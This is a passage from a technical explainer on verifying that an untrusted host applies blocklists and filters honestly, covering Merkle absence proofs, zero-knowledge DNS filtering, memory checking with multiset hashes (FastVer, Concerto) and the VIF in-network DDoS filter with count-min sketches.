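Suppose the client wants every entry under "example.com", and the list has nine. A sorted tree can show that the host left none out, if the nine are next to each other in the list. The host sends them along with the entries just before and after them. The verifier checks that the eleven positions are consecutive and that the outer two entries are outside the domain. If the host drops one of the nine, the positions have a gap. Besides the entries themselves, the proof needs at most 38 hashes, however many entries match. The sorted tree works for any interval in the list's order, while the keyword digests in the first section reveal omissions only for keywords that somebody has prepared in advance.

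A domain and its subdomains share an ending, so sorting names alphabetically can separate them. Grubbs and colleagues therefore reverse each name before sorting, so that "foo.example.com" becomes "moc.elpmaxe.oof", which begins with the reversed form of "example.com". This lets them enforce the common rule that an entry also blocks all its subdomains. To prove that a name is not blocked, the prover shows the two entries on either side of it in the sorted list of reversed names, and the check confirms that the reversed name begins with neither. The check compares whole parts between dots, so an entry for "example.com" does not block "bexample.com".

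This rule needs a carefully prepared list. If the list contains both "example.com" and "cdn.example.com", the neighbour before "moc.elpmaxe.oof" is "moc.elpmaxe.ndc". That is not a prefix of "moc.elpmaxe.oof", so "foo.example.com" passes although its parent domain is listed. The publisher has to remove "cdn.example.com", which "example.com" already covers. An unrelated entry such as "by-example.com" causes the same failure, because the hyphen sorts before the dot in the usual character order. Adding a dot to the end of every reversed name fixes the hyphen problem. Alternatively, the host can prove separately that "foo.example.com", "example.com" and "com" are all absent, which also works with a sparse tree.

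A host can also hide an entry when the list is stored in several layers. eLSM is built on a log-structured merge tree, which collects recent changes in a small layer and periodically merges them into larger, older ones. Each layer has its own Merkle tree, and the enclave keeps all the roots. In Li and colleagues' example, key Z has records with timestamps 7 and 6 in the second layer and an older one in the third. The host must prove that Z is absent from the first layer and then present the record with timestamp 7. The search can stop at the second layer because the third contains only older data.

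If the host returns a key's record with timestamp 6 when a newer one with timestamp 7 exists, the verifier can detect this from the proof. Records of the same key form a hash chain, so the host can't connect the older record to the root without also sending the newer one. For a blocklist stored this way, showing that an item is not listed requires a proof of absence from every layer, because a host that could skip the newest layer could hide the latest additions.

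Li and colleagues tested the system on a laptop with 3 gigabytes of data and found it 1.5 to 4 times slower than the same kind of store without protection. They also claim completeness for range queries, but explain the protocol only for single keys and leave the security analysis to a technical report.

A filter that searches for blocked phrases anywhere in a text needs many more proofs than a single lookup. A phrase could begin at any character, so a text of 2,000 characters needs 2,000 proofs. For each starting point, the host can show the two list entries that the rest of the text would fall between in sorted order, and the verifier checks that the rest of the text doesn't begin with either entry. As with domains, no entry in the list may begin with another entry. The proofs for the whole text require at most 2.56 megabytes and about 80,000 hash computations, which is feasible. The alternatives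 are to check the computation of the search itself or to run the search in an enclave. Grubbs and colleagues cite several network filters that use enclaves, and they leave scanning with their own method to future work.

### When the query is secret

An ordinary Merkle proof reveals the client's query to the host, which needs it to find the right path. A client that wants to keep its queries secret could download the list and do the lookup itself, but then nobody else would know whether it had done so. Schools in the United States and commercial internet providers in Britain must by law block adult content. They do this by filtering DNS queries, the requests that turn a domain name into a network address, but encrypted DNS hides those queries from them.

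Grubbs and colleagues propose a compromise in which the user's own computer produces the proof and a middlebox, a device on the network that inspects passing traffic, verifies it. The computer downloads the blocklist when it joins the network. With every encrypted query, it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted message contains a query for a name that is not on the list and reveals nothing else. The middlebox lets the message through only if the proof is valid.

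To make the proof, the computer decrypts the message, extracts the domain name and checks the two neighbouring entries against the root, all inside the proof system. The name and both paths remain secret. The middlebox sees only the encrypted message, the public data of the connection and a 128-byte proof.

The decryption step needs special care because TLS 1.3, the standard encryption protocol for web traffic, does not tie an encrypted message to a single plaintext. A user could send a forbidden query and base the proof on a different key that decrypts the same bytes to a harmless one. Grubbs and colleagues prevent this by also basing the proof on the messages that set up the connection, which together with the encrypted message allow only one plaintext.

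The team tested the method on a blocklist of two million adult domains, about 50 megabytes. On an eight-core server, a proof took 3.1 seconds for one form of encrypted DNS and 6.8 seconds for another, and checking it took less than 5 milliseconds. Most of the computation is decryption and parsing. Searching the blocklist takes about 40,000 elementary operations, out of a total of 195,000 in the faster case and 495,000 in the slower one. Setting up a connection takes roughly another 14 seconds, but a DNS connection can stay open for a long time. Building the tree took almost two hours, which the team attributes to its own unoptimised code for Poseidon, a hash function that suits zero-knowledge proofs.

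Grubbs and colleagues consider this nearly practical for encrypted DNS. In *Zombie*, a later paper by much the same team, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues call the earlier performance impractically poor. Their system does most of the work in idle times between requests, which they say brings the approach "to the verge of practicality".

### When the list is secret

Publishers often have reason to hide a blocklist, since it may be proprietary and reading it could help people evade it. Grubbs and colleagues outline, but did not implement, a way to hide the entries. The operator chooses a secret exponent x and gives users H(D)^x for each listed name D, computed in a mathematical group where recovering x is impractical. The user needs the operator's help to look up a name, but the operator must not learn the name.

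Here is the exchange with small numbers, taking remainders after division by 23. Suppose the name hashes to 4 and the operator's exponent is 3, so the value to look for is 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18. The user picks a random exponent, 6, and sends 4^6 = 4,096, which leaves 2. The operator replies with 2^3 = 8. The user squares the reply to get 64, which again leaves 18. Squaring cancels the sixth power because 6 × 2 = 12 and powers in this group repeat every 11 exponents, so the twelfth power equals the first. The operator sees only the number 2, which could have come from any name. The user learns only whether this one name is on the list.

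The exchange gives a dishonest operator a new way to hide an entry. If the operator uses the wrong exponent in its reply, say 5 instead of 3, the user ends up with 12 and finds no match for a listed name. If the user relies on a "not listed" result, the operator must also prove that it used the same exponent as for the list.

Thomas and colleagues blind their entries in a similar way. They also encrypt each supplier's signature under a key derived from the entry itself, so users can read the signature only for an item they already have. If the software blocks a user's item, the user can take that signature to a judge or a journalist and dispute the entry. Thomas and colleagues report that none of eight earlier proposals for such lists could prove who had added an entry or that all users had the same list.

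In 2021, Apple planned to detect known images of child sexual abuse in its photo service. Bellare explains in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* that the system would report a user only when the number of matching photos exceeded a threshold, and that users would not learn the contents of the database. Researchers call this technique private hash matching. Users of such a system cannot tell whether the list also contains political cartoons.

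Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, look for checks that the public could make without seeing the list. Scheffler and colleagues present three protocols:

- External groups certify that they approve the list.
- The operator proves that a particular piece of lawful content is not on it.
- Users eventually receive a notice if a false match has affected them.

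The second proof shows that an item is not on a hidden list. It covers only that item, so a proof for one cartoon does not show whether other cartoons are on the list. The certificate covers the whole list, but the public has to trust the groups' judgement. Scheffler and colleagues write that technology alone cannot fully resolve these problems.

### What counts as the same item

All these proofs apply to exact strings. "HTTP://Example.com:80/a" and "http://example.com/a" lead to the same page, because host names are case-insensitive and port 80 is the default, but their hashes are unrelated. If the publisher lists one form and the client submits the other, the host can give a valid proof that the submitted item is absent, even though the list includes the same page.

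The publisher and the verifier have to normalise items in the same way before hashing them, and the publisher should sign the version of the rules along with the root. The verifier has to normalise items itself, because an untrusted host could change a listed address into an unlisted one. This makes the normalisation code part of the trusted computing base. The verifier will miss variants of listed addresses if the rules are too narrow, and it will block unlisted pages if they are too broad. For example, a rule that ignores capitals in the path would treat "/A" and "/a" as the same page, though they may be different documents.

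No such set of rules exists for images. Even a slight change to an image produces an entirely different cryptographic hash, as *Privacy-Enhanced Robust Image Hashing with Bloom Filters* explains, so a resized copy of a listed picture counts as a new item. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes because they give similar pictures similar values. Thomas and colleagues use SHA-256 instead for lists on users' devices, because attackers can make a harmless picture whose perceptual hash matches an entry, or alter a listed picture slightly so that its perceptual hash no longer matches.

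Perceptual hashes also make absence much harder to prove. The host has to show that no entry is close to the item's hash, but two values that differ in a single bit can be far apart in a sorted list. If the hashes have 64 bits and the filter counts a difference of up to 10 bits as a match, about 184 billion values lie within that distance of any picture's hash, too many for the host to prove absent one by one. It takes less work for the verifier to read the whole list for every picture. A list of a million entries at 8 bytes each is 8 megabytes, which the verifier can hash and compare with the publisher's commitment while it counts the differing bits.

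For the screening service, the list of fingerprints can catch only exact copies of known texts. The classifier has to catch rewritten versions.

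## Checking a changing store in batches

The screening service also keeps data that changes with nearly every request. Suppose it stops serving a user after blocking three of their texts. For a million users it needs a million strike counters, which the host stores. The host can keep a favoured user in service simply by reporting one strike when there have been three.

Clarke, Devadas and colleagues point out in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* that an authentication code on each counter does not stop the host from replaying an old record with its valid tag. A hash tree prevents this, but every update changes the root, so the verifier has to process updates one after another.

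Blum, Evans, Gemmel, Kannan and Naor posed the general problem, called memory checking, in 1991. A checker with a small reliable memory sits between a user and a large memory that an adversary may control. The checker passes on the user's reads and writes, adds some of its own, and must detect when a read returns anything other than the value last written to that location.

In *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues distinguish, as that first work did, between online and offline checkers. An online checker verifies each answer before the user sees it, while an offline checker passes the answers on and reports only at the end of a sequence whether any were wrong. Offline checking gives a weaker guarantee but requires far less overhead.

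### What it costs to judge every answer

Blum's group built a tree-based online checker that needs reliable memory only for a cryptographic key. For a store of n entries, it accesses on the order of log n locations per operation. The group also had a checker that needs no cryptography but accesses about n/p locations per operation, where p is the number of bits of reliable memory. With 4 kilobytes of reliable memory and a million 32-bit counters, this second checker accesses roughly 1,000 locations for every read or write.

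For three decades nobody knew whether a cleverer online checker could do much better than the tree. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, settled the question in 2024. They proved that every online checker satisfies

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

where q is the number of locations in the untrusted memory that the checker touches per operation. In words, each additional location can shrink the reliable memory by at most a fixed power of log n. If the reliable memory is substantially smaller than the store (at most n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0), then q must grow at least in proportion to log n / log log n. That ratio is about 4.6 for a million entries and 7.5 for a million million. The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so it says how the cost grows but gives no exact minimum for a particular store.

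Boyle and colleagues retell an argument by Dwork's group that gives such a bound in the simplest case, where the checker touches one fixed location for each entry. Alice wants to send Bob four random bits, 0110. Both already have a memory full of zeros and the checker's private state for it. Alice uses the checker to write a 1 at positions 2 and 3, then sends Bob only the new private state. Bob combines it with the old memory and reads all four positions. Nothing has changed at positions 1 and 4, so the checker confirms the 0. At positions 2 and 3 the old memory is out of date, and a sound checker can't confirm a 0 there. Bob writes down a 1 wherever he gets any other result, including an error, and recovers 0110. Since nobody can compress n random bits into fewer than n, the private state must be as large as the memory the checker guards.

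Dwork and colleagues extended this argument to checkers that touch more locations, as long as the locations for each entry are fixed in advance. The 2024 proof also covers checkers whose locations are random or depend on what they have already read. It holds under any cryptographic assumption, even for a checker that fails a third of the time when the memory works correctly. Known designs match the bound up to a constant factor.

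A designer can still shift work between reads and writes. In one design by Dwork and colleagues, each node of a tree has a timestamp that counts the writes below it, and each link from a node to a child has a tag that covers both timestamps. A read checks only the tags along one path. A write changes the timestamps on the path, so the checker must renew the tags on every link from a changed node to its children. If every node has 1,024 children, a tree over 2^20 entries is two levels deep, so a read checks two tags and a write renews about 2,000. This suits a blocklist that clients consult thousands of times between updates, but it doesn't help with strike counters, because adding a strike takes a read and a write.

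Boyle and colleagues point out that the lower bound does not apply to offline checkers. With an offline checker, Bob would receive four zeros and then a single warning that something was wrong. He couldn't tell which bits to change, so he couldn't recover Alice's message.

### Two sets that have to match

In the offline method, the verifier keeps a clock and two sets of records, the read-set and the write-set. Every record in the host's memory includes the time at which the verifier last handled it. Each read or write, as Dwork and colleagues describe the procedure, goes like this:

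1. The host presents the record with its value and timestamp.
2. The verifier checks that the timestamp is earlier than the present time and adds the record to the read-set.
3. The verifier gives the record the present time as its new timestamp, along with the new value if the operation is a write. It adds this version to the write-set and returns it to the host.
4. The clock moves forward.

At the end of the batch, the host presents every record in the store once more, and the verifier adds them to the read-set. If the host was honest, each version the verifier handed out has come back exactly once, so the two sets are equal. Dwork and colleagues cite the proof that, provided the timestamp check never fails, the sets are equal only if the memory worked correctly.

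The FastVer paper (Arasu et al.) illustrates this with a single-key database. A client stores the value 4 and then reads it. Below, "4@1" means the value 4 with timestamp 1.

| Step | Host presents | Read-set | Write-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | empty@0 |
| Put 4 | empty@0 | empty@0 | empty@0, 4@1 |
| Get | 4@1 | empty@0, 4@1 | empty@0, 4@1, 4@2 |
| Final scan | 4@2 | empty@0, 4@1, 4@2 | empty@0, 4@1, 4@2 |

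Now suppose the host lies and answers the read with 5.

| Step | Host presents | Read-set | Write-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | empty@0 |
| Put 4 | empty@0 | empty@0 | empty@0, 4@1 |
| Get | 5@1 | empty@0, 5@1 | empty@0, 4@1, 5@2 |
| Final scan | 5@2 | empty@0, 5@1, 5@2 | empty@0, 4@1, 5@2 |

The verifier could not detect at the time of the read that 5 was wrong, and the client received it. The final comparison fails because 5@1 is in the read-set but not in the write-set. The host can't repair this by presenting something else in the final scan, because the clock has already passed 1 and the verifier will never issue a record 5@1.

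Without timestamps, the same lie would succeed. The verifier writes back whatever value it was shown, so after the read, the read-set would contain "empty" and 5, and the write-set would contain "empty", 4 and 5. The host would then present the true value, 4, in the final scan, and the sets would match. Timestamps prevent this because the version the verifier writes back always has a later timestamp than the one it read.

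The check in step 2 prevents another attack. At time 2, the host could present 5@2. If the verifier accepted it and wrote back exactly the same record, the host could again balance the sets by presenting 4@1 at the end. The verifier refuses 5@2 because its timestamp is not earlier than the current time. Clarke and colleagues instead move the clock past any timestamp that the host presents.

### Comparing the sets without storing them

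After a million operations, each set has about a million records, far too many for a verifier with a few kilobytes of memory. The verifier therefore keeps only a hash of each set, which it must be able to update one record at a time. Because the records come back in a different order from the one in which they went out, it needs a hash that, unlike an ordinary one, doesn't depend on the order of its input.

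Clarke and colleagues introduced functions of this kind and called them multiset hashes. (A multiset is a set in which an item can occur more than once.) In one version, the verifier uses a secret key to turn each record into a large number, then adds the numbers and keeps only a fixed number of final digits. If it keeps three digits, records that become 412, 907 and 350 add up to 1,669 in any order, which leaves 669. If the host replaces the record behind 907 with one that becomes 211, the result is 973. A real system uses numbers of about 128 bits, which makes a chance match practically impossible. Without the key, the host can't calculate which false records would give the right sum.

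Blum's group had used ε-biased hash functions, which are simpler. Clarke and colleagues object that these catch random errors but are not secure against an active attacker. Unlike a failing memory chip, an attacker can look for corruptions that the hash function misses.

Dwork and colleagues judge the original design more favourably. They call the security of Blum's offline checker information-theoretic, meaning that it needs no cryptographic assumption, and they require the hash function to be secret. If an attacker chooses two different sets without knowing the function, the sets have the same hash with a probability of at most 1/2^k, where the designer chooses k. The two assessments are compatible if the original functions are safe only as long as the attacker learns nothing about them. Cryptographic functions remain safe when the attacker learns more. Clarke and colleagues add a term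 based on a nonce for cases where the attacker can see the hashes. Without it, an attacker who collected enough hashes could combine them to construct a false set that matches.

A later design shortens the timestamps by advancing the clock only when the host presents a timestamp that has reached the clock's current value, rather than with every operation as in the original design. The drawback is that the host now influences the clock. By setting a stored timestamp back, it can make the verifier add the same record to the write-set several times.

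The choice of hash depends on whether a record can occur twice. A faster version combines the numbers by exclusive-or, which gives zero when a number is combined with itself. Two copies of a record therefore cancel out, so the multisets {a, b, b} and {a, c, c} have the same hash, and counting the records does not distinguish them. Addition does not cancel duplicates in this way. Exclusive-or is safe with the original clock, because the verifier never hands out two versions with the same timestamp.

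### Shortening the final scan

With the hashes in place, each operation takes a small, constant amount of work, and the final scan becomes the largest part of the work. Even if only 3,000 of the million users sent a request during the batch, the verifier still has to read all million counters.

Dwork and colleagues scan only the used locations. The host keeps these in a linked list, and the verifier remembers where the list starts and ends. The list needs no protection, because if the host drops a counter from it, the last version of that counter remains unmatched in the write-set and the comparison fails. The host could also link the list back to itself so that the scan never ends, so the verifier limits the number of steps. This works well for short runs, but the list includes every location used since the store was empty, so a service that runs for months will end up scanning the locations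 of most of its users.

*Concerto* (2017), a key-value store built around deferred checks, runs the scans repeatedly. Each scan completes one batch, called an epoch, and starts the next. The paper's abstract reports performance within a factor of two of leading stores without integrity checks. According to Arasu and colleagues, Concerto's best throughput was about 3 million operations a second, but clients had to wait tens of seconds for confirmation with a database of only 10 million records. The host's threads also had to share one verifier clock and one log.

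FastVer combines this approach with hash trees. Its verifier can protect a record in three ways:

- It keeps the record in its own memory. This needs no hashing, but there is room for very few records. In the tests, each verifier thread had space for 512.
- It enters the record in the write-set and checks it at the end of the batch. This is cheap per operation, but each such record lengthens the scan.
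- It stores a hash of the record in the parent node of a hash tree. A record protected in this way costs nothing in the scan, but using it can require a hash for every level of the tree.

The busiest records belong in the first group, moderately busy ones in the second, and the rest in the third. The host can move a record between groups at any time. A wrong decision slows the system down, and a dishonest one causes a check to fail.

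The combination works because FastVer treats the nodes of the tree as ordinary records, so the verifier can protect them in the same three ways. In a balanced tree over 2^27 (about 134 million) counters, for example, the verifier might enter the 2^17 (about 131,000) nodes at level 17 in the write-set. To use a rarely needed counter, it then follows the tree up only to level 17, which takes 10 hashes instead of 27. The scan covers those nodes and the counters used in the current batch, instead of all 134 million counters. A deeper level would mean fewer hashes per counter but a longer scan.

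The verifier also saves work by delaying changes to the tree. If two neighbouring counters change while their parent node is in the verifier's memory, the verifier updates only the parent. The nodes above get one combined change when the parent is removed from memory. FastVer sorts each batch of updates by key before applying them to the tree, which makes such cases more common.

Each thread has its own verifier clock, memory and pair of hashes, and the threads combine their hashes only at the end of the batch. Records can move between threads. If a thread with clock 90 receives a record with timestamp 100, it first moves its clock past 100. The clocks are tamper-proof but not secret, so the host can calculate the timestamp the verifier will assign and continue without waiting for the verifier.

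A client receives its approval in two parts. The verifier first signs a provisional validation containing the key, the value, the client's nonce and the batch number. This confirms only that the verifier has recorded the operation. When the batch passes, the verifier signs the batch number. Only the two signatures together show that the value was right, so a client that accepts the first one alone has no protection against a false value.

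### How fast it runs

Arasu and colleagues tested FastVer on a two-socket Intel Xeon server with 512 gigabytes of memory and 32 worker threads. Keys and values were 8 bytes long. Each run of the main tests had about 4 billion operations, half reads and half writes, with some keys accessed much more often than others. The server had no enclave hardware, so the team simulated an enclave using ordinary function calls with added delays. On a smaller cloud machine with a real Intel SGX enclave and 8 threads, FastVer reached about 90% of the simulation's speed.

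FastVer exceeded the 50 million operations a second mentioned earlier at every database size. The paper's introduction also gives a confirmation time of less than a second, but FastVer did not achieve both at once on the largest database, which had 128 million records. There, it confirmed results in under a second only at about 10 million operations a second, and it could be up to 10 times slower than FASTER, the same store without checks. To keep FastVer within a factor of two of FASTER's speed, clients had to accept delays of tens of seconds.

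Arasu and colleagues report about 10,000 operations a second for plain hash trees in one part of the paper, but they measured roughly ten times as many in their own benchmark. That benchmark compares the methods more fairly because it uses a single thread, the same 64 million records and a simple array in place of FASTER.

| Method | Operations per second, one thread |
|---|---|
| Hash tree, with or without verifier memory for nodes | about 100,000 |
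| Hash tree with room for 1,000 records, keys in sorted order | about 1 million |
| Deferred checks | over 10 million |

Part of the difference comes from the hash functions. The team's multiset hash, which uses encryption instructions built into the processor, ran at 3.2 gigabytes per second, while the tree's hash ran at about 0.4.

With deferred checks, every read changes a timestamp, so it is also a write for the verifier. Stores that clients mostly read therefore gain no advantage, and FastVer performed about equally well across different mixtures of reads and writes.

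### What may happen before the batch closes

The screening service, at 1,000 requests a second, does not need batch checking. Each request takes one blocklist lookup and one counter update, which makes 2,000 operations a second. Even the lower figure for plain hash trees is five times that, so the service can check each answer immediately and avoid provisional verdicts. Batches become worthwhile when the state changes much faster, for example in a network filter that updates a counter for each packet, or in a service that keeps 50 counters per user and handles 10,000 requests a second.

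Such a service has to decide which actions to take on a provisional verdict. This depends mainly on whether it can undo the action and how much harm a delay would cause.

| Action | Before the batch closes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a text | Yes | The service can release it a moment later. |
| Add a strike to a counter | Yes | The strike is part of the same batch and becomes invalid with it. |
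| Show a text to the user | Only if an occasional wrong release is tolerable | Nobody can make the user forget it. |
| Make a payment or delete a file at a model's request | No | The damage may be permanent. |
| Close an account for good | No | Waiting a few seconds costs almost nothing. |

Users may not notice the wait, because a language model often takes several seconds to write an answer. If the service looks up the strike counter when the request arrives and batches close every second, the verdict will usually be final before the answer is finished. A service that displays the answer word by word would have to hold back the first words until the verdict is final.

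Keeping the blocklist and the counters in separate stores also helps, because the verifier can check the blocklist with an immediate proof and leave only the counters to the batch. A false counter may then let a suspended user continue for a few seconds, but it can't get a listed item past the filter.

A failed comparison does not identify the wrong answer. If a batch covers ten seconds at 10,000 requests a second, one false counter means that any of 100,000 verdicts could be wrong. Dwork and colleagues note that a checker guarantees nothing about later answers once it has reported an error, so the service can't simply continue with the next batch. It has to return to the state at the end of the last successful batch and process the requests again. This requires a copy of that state and a log of the requests, both stored somewhere besides the host.

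The host can also leave a batch open indefinitely, because it decides when the verifier runs. The verdicts then remain provisional, and no check ever fails. Clients therefore need a deadline, after which they treat an open batch as a failed one. The deadline should be somewhat longer than the slowest scan by an honest host, so that clients don't mistake heavy load for an attack.

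## Detecting traffic that never passed through the filter

All the checks so far start with an item that reached the verifier. If the host sends an item around the filter, the verifier never issues a verdict on it, and the verifier's existing records remain correct.

Email can bypass a filter without any malice. Many organisations route their incoming mail through a cloud filtering service, which passes clean messages to the company that hosts the mailboxes. If the hosting company also accepts messages from elsewhere, a sender can skip the filter by delivering to it directly. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unfiltered*, examined edu and com domains that use popular filtering services and found that senders could do this at 80% of the organisations.

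VIF (Verifiable In-network Filtering) is designed to expose deliberate bypasses. Gong, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Verifiable In-network Filtering for DDoS defense*, developed it for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a victim's network with traffic. Such a flood is best stopped far from the victim, in one of the large transit networks that carry traffic between other networks. The transit network is the host, and the victim is the client, which sends the host a rule such as "drop 50% of the web connections addressed to us".

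The host may have reasons to apply a different rule from the one the victim requested. It could drop 20% of the traffic from one neighbouring network and 80% of a competitor's, then blame the victim's request. Or it could receive 50 Gb/s of traffic, send only 10 Gb/s through its filter to save money, and let the rest pass unexamined. The victim doesn't know what traffic arrived at the host, so it can't detect either practice directly.

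VIF runs the filter inside an enclave, which also acts as the verifier. The victim uses attestation to confirm which code the enclave runs, then sends its rules over an encrypted channel. The host can't change the rules, but it still controls everything that happens to a packet outside the enclave.

### Why the filter ignores time and history

The host decides when each packet reaches the enclave and which packets come before it. Suppose a rule blocks any source that sends more than 100 packets a second. The host can get a flood past the rule by delaying packets so that only 90 a second reach the enclave. It can get an innocent source blocked by inserting 100 forged packets with that source's address. It can also delay messages from the enclave's time source. If this slows the enclave's clock to half speed, a source sending 60 packets a second appears to send 120.

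In general, a filter's decision has the form

f((p, a), (p1, a1), (p2, a2), …)

where p is the packet, a is its arrival time, and the other pairs are earlier packets with their arrival times. Gong and colleagues require this to equal f(p), so that the decision depends on the packet alone. A filter with this property is called stateless. VIF's filter uses only the packet's five-tuple, which consists of the source and destination addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. This is enough to stop floods that aim to fill the victim's lines, but not more complicated attacks on particular applications.

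A stateless filter can still apply a rule like "drop 50%". The enclave hashes the five-tuple together with a secret number and allows the packet if the hash is in the lower half of its range. All packets of a connection therefore get the same decision, and attackers can't calculate in advance which connections will pass. The host also gains nothing by submitting a packet twice. If the enclave made a new random choice each time, the host could resubmit a packet until it got the decision it wanted.

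The screening service's blocklist lookup is stateless once the list version is fixed, but its strike counters keep state between requests. A host could therefore get a user suspended by submitting harmful texts in that user's name. The service can prevent this by having each user's software number its requests and tag them using a key, so the verifier can reject any the host invented. VIF can't do the same because its packets come from senders who share no key with the enclave.

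### Three ways around the filter

Gong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bypass, each of which leaves a discrepancy for somebody outside the host to find.

| Bypass | What the host does | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop before filtering | It discards a packet before the enclave sees it. | The neighbouring network that delivered the packet, by comparing what it sent with the enclave's log of incoming packets |
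| Drop after filtering | It discards a packet that the enclave allowed. | The victim, by comparing what it received with the enclave's log of allowed packets |
| Injection after filtering | It forwards a copy of a packet that the enclave rejected. | The victim, by the same comparison |

Inserting a packet before the filter doesn't count as a bypass. The filter treats the extra packet like any other, and the packet can't influence decisions about the rest.

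The enclave authenticates both logs, so the host can't alter them on the way to the victim and neighbours who compare them. A victim that finds a discrepancy can end the arrangement, and a neighbour can send its traffic through another network. Gong and colleagues suggest filtering in rounds of a few minutes, so that a victim can quickly leave a dishonest host.

### A sketch worked by hand

A complete list of packets would soon fill the enclave's roughly 92 megabytes of usable memory. VIF therefore logs packets in count-min sketches, compact summaries that Cormode and Muthukrishnan introduced in *An improved data stream summary* (2005). A sketch is a grid of counters. For each packet, one hash function per row selects a counter in that row, and the enclave adds 1 to it. A connection's estimated packet count is the smallest value among its counters, one from each row.

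Here is a small sketch with two rows. The first has five counters and uses the remainder of the connection's number after division by 5. The second has seven counters and uses the remainder after division by 7. The enclave allows nine packets:

- connection 12: three packets, in counter 2 of row 1 and counter 5 of row 2
- connection 22: two packets, in counter 2 of row 1 and counter 1 of row 2
- connection 33: four packets, in counter 3 of row 1 and counter 5 of row 2

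An estimate can be too high but never too low. Connection 12 shares a counter with another connection in both rows. Its counters contain 5 and 7, so its estimate is 5, although the true number is 3. For the other two connections, the smaller counter gives the exact number.

Now the host drops one packet of connection 22 and injects two packets of connection 40, which the filter had rejected. The victim builds its own sketch from the packets it receives and subtracts the enclave's sketch from it.

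| | Row 1, counters 0 to 4 | Row 2, counters 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave's log of allowed packets | 0, 0, 5, 4, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0 |
| Victim's log of received packets | 2, 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 |
| Difference | +2, 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, +2, 0 |

The negative entries are in connection 22's counters and the positive ones are in connection 40's. A single count of all packets would be easier to fool, because if the host dropped one packet and injected one, the total would be nine on both sides. Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues likewise warn in *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* that forged packets can mislead a simple counter.

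VIF's sketches have about 65,000 counters per row and take up roughly a megabyte each. VIF logs allowed packets by their full five-tuple but incoming packets only by source address, which makes it easier for the host to hide packets it drops before filtering. The host can discard a request and insert a worthless packet with the same source address, and the neighbour's comparison will not detect the swap.

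Shared counters can also hide losses from a neighbour, because it knows only its own traffic while the enclave's log covers everyone's. Suppose the numbers in the example are source addresses and a neighbour sent four packets from address 12. The host dropped one, but the enclave's log gives an estimate of 5, so the neighbour sees no shortfall. In an attack from 250,000 machines, the size of one botnet that Gong and colleagues simulated, about four sources share each counter. A neighbour that loses 80% of its traffic would still notice a shortfall across many addresses, but it could easily miss a few dropped packets.

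### Speed and scale

Gong and colleagues tested one enclave with 3,000 rules on a four-core machine with a 10 Gb/s link. It kept up with the link for packets of 256 bytes or more, and reached 8 Gb/s for 64-byte packets, which require many more decisions per second. Throughput fell rapidly beyond about 3,000 rules, a drop the team attributes partly to the growing lookup table.

Filtering larger attacks requires several enclaves, with an untrusted load balancer distributing packets among them. Each enclave reports any packet it receives that doesn't match its share of the rules. If the load balancer drops packets instead, comparing the logs can reveal it.

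The paper says that VIF scales to 150,000 rules and 500 Gb/s, but the team didn't filter traffic at that scale. They ran the algorithm that divides the rules among the enclaves, assuming a total load of 500 Gb/s, and it took at most 40 seconds for up to 150,000 rules. They estimated the hardware by multiplying the single-machine result by 50, which gives 50 servers at about $2,000 each.

VIF adds 1,206 lines of trusted code to DPDK, a packet-processing library of about 64,000 lines. The new code makes up less than 2% of the software that has to work correctly.

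### Altered contents

VIF is fast partly because it leaves each packet in the host's memory. The enclave copies only the five-tuple, the packet's size and a pointer to the rest. Once the enclave has allowed a packet, the host can overwrite its contents, for example by changing the account number in an unencrypted payment message. The addresses and ports stay the same, so the sketches still match.

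VIF's rules depend only on addresses and ports, so its decision is still right for the altered packet. The screening service's verdict depends on the text, so a log that ignores the text would be almost useless.

Goldberg and colleagues describe a sketch of packet contents that lets a sender and a receiver check how many packets were lost or changed between them. Both hash all of each packet except the few header fields that routers normally change. The hash selects one counter and a sign, and they add +1 or −1 to that counter. When the sender subtracts one sketch from the other, the packets that arrived intact cancel out.

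The sender then squares the remaining counters and adds the squares. One missing packet leaves a counter at +1 or −1, so the sum is 1. If two missing packets share a counter, they leave it at either 0 or ±2, with equal probability. The squares, 0 and 4, average 2, which is the correct number. The sum therefore estimates the number of missing packets plus the number of new ones. An altered packet counts as one missing and one new.

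For 10 million packets, this sketch needs only 250 to 600 bytes. Hashing takes the most computation because it has to read each packet completely. When Gong and colleagues tested a version of VIF that copied whole packets into the enclave, it reached 10 Gb/s for packets of 256 bytes or more. Copying the contents into the enclave therefore appears practical for ordinary traffic, though that test did not include hashing them.

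### Finding a substitute that fits the sketch

A host that knows the hash functions can choose its injected packets to hide the dropped ones. In the small example, connections 12 and 47 leave the same remainders after division by 5 and by 7, so the host can drop a packet from connection 12 and inject one from connection 47 without changing either row. Adding 35 to any connection's number gives such a substitute.

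VIF's sketches are larger, but they use linear hash functions, which are also simple arithmetic. With about 65,000 counters in each of two rows, a random connection matches a given one in both rows with a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion. The host can choose any of 2^48 combinations of source address and source port, so about 65,000 of them match any given connection. A computer can find one in minutes by trial, even without exploiting the arithmetic. The host could then cut off a legitimate customer and send the victim an equal number of worthless packets.

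The usual defence is to keep the hash functions secret. Goldberg and colleagues cite their earlier proof that every secure protocol for this task needs a secret shared by the sender and the receiver. In their protocol, the two derive a new hash key for each interval, which typically lasts a tenth of a second. The key must stay secret only until the receiver has the interval's packets, because the host can't add any after that.

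In VIF, the enclave could choose a new key for each round and send it to the victim over the encrypted channel. Neighbouring networks are harder to protect. The largest exchange point in VIF's deployment study, in São Paulo, has 2,082 member networks, and if they all shared one key, a dishonest host would need only one accomplice among them to learn it. A separate one-megabyte sketch for each member wouldn't fit in the enclave, but 600-byte sketches would take about 1.2 megabytes in total.

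### Loss further along the path

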